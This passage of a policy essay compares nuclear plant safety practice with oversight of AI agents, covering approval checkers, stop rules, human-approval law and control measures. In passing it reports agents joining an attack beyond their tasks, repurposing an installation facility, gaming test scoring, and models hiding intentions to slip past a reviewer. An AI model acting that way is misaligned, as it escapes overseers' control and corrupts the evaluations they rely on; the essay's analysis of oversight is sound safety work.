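| Who or what approves an action? | No general rule | An automatic checker, for actions not already on a safe list | A separate AI agent, for actions that leave the sandbox |
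| What triggers a stop? | A person using a stop button or similar | Three refusals in a row or 20 in total | Repeated refusals |
| What happens then? | The system halts in a safe state | The user approves actions by hand; an unattended run ends | The run stops |
| Who may widen permissions? | No rule | Users, within limits their company can set | Users, for one action or one session |
| Does the law require it? | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |

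The developers' rules are closer than Article 14 to the allocation proposed here because they include an automatic stop. Article 14 gives people the power to stop a system but has no rule on automatic stopping or on who may restart the system afterwards. However, a developer can change a product setting at any time. OpenAI monitors how often users override its reviewer and whether agents try to game it, which is similar to the monitoring ONR expects after a plant starts up.

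### Should the law require human approval?

Human approval is most useful when it is unclear what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asked an agent to tidy up a project knows whether that included deleting a colleague's files. Requiring approval also makes a named person responsible and prevents a company from quietly removing the check to save time. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it concedes that the automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who checks every action carefully.

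Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, disputes the value of requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making it seem acceptable to use flawed systems. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review.

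Green wrote about government decisions, but his argument also applies to AI agents. A company could give an agent far more access than its task needs and cite the approval button as the safeguard. If its staff refused only one dangerous request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the button would mainly shift blame onto the staff. Green demands evidence that the oversight works, which is close to what ONR means by substantiation.

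Johnsen and Park make a related distinction between oversight and "meaningful human control", which they define as people's ability to control a whole system of humans, technology and organisation so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability. This definition gives more responsibility to designers, who have to provide manageable workloads and displays that people can understand at a glance. They base their advice on published research, interviews and accident cases, and have not measured how much it improves control of an AI agent.

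The law would be hard to enforce in any case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers understand a system well enough. A practical test is to plant dangerous requests for reviewers to catch, as Anthropic did. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of them has less than a 2 per cent chance of catching two in a row, so a short exercise would expose ineffective oversight. The exercise should take place outside live work, as with control room crews.

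A sensible law would require human approval of an AI agent's plans, irreversible actions and lasting changes to permissions. It would also require evidence that the approvers catch errors planted to test them. Requiring approval for every action would probably make these approvals worse, because people would reach them after hundreds of trivial ones.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

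A reactor has a known safe state as long as cooling continues, but not every software task has one. If an agent stops halfway through moving records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. Designers can often adapt the method by dividing the work into steps that are either finished or completely undone. They should define the safe state before each task starts. If an agent runs a live service that cannot simply stop, a conventional program has to be ready to take over. Without either arrangement, the agent should not run unattended.

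Listing the functions is harder too. A valve can open, close or stick, whereas an agent that can write programs can do almost anything the computer allows. In July, OpenAI's agents turned an ordinary software installation facility into a message board. Designers can still list what the agent may reach and block everything else. They can also list harmful outcomes, such as leaked data, destroyed files, altered records and wider permissions, and protect against each one whatever its cause. ONR uses similar reasoning for severe accidents. This adaptation is only partial, because an agent may find a harmful use for something it is allowed to reach.

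Nuclear plants change slowly enough that a full safety review every ten years can keep up. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic saw no jumps in turn length when it released new models, and suggests that users' growing trust explains part of the increase. The division of work between users and an AI agent may therefore shift without anyone deciding that it should.

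In principle, the company can remedy this by using a fixed version of the model, limiting the length of runs, and repeating the tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. The tests must cover old cases as well as new ones. After Anthropic strengthened its checker against attacks devised by the British firm Apollo Research, the checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

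Failure data are scarce for both reactors and agents, though engineers can test agents much faster. A single protection system would take 320 days to complete 46,000 tests, while a company running 1,000 copies of an agent at once could finish that many in under eight hours. But the tests have to resemble real work, and OpenAI's July agents spent much of their effort working out how the test would score them. Good results may then show only how an agent behaves when it expects to be scored. Designers can use mass testing to find faults and compare versions, but they should be wary of treating the result as a failure rate in service.

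The hardest difference to accommodate is that an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may look for a way around its limits. According to METR, agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

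Nuclear designers treat people who work against the plant's protection as a security problem. A company can likewise treat an agent as a possibly disloyal employee, give it only the access it needs, and keep the stop control, the records and the power to grant permissions out of its reach. The reliability calculation is less useful against such an agent. The estimate of one successful harmful attempt in 59 years assumed that the checker and the network list would fail independently, which would be false if the agent searched for a request that could pass both. A designer could still use the calculation to compare arrangements, but not to support the 59-year figure.
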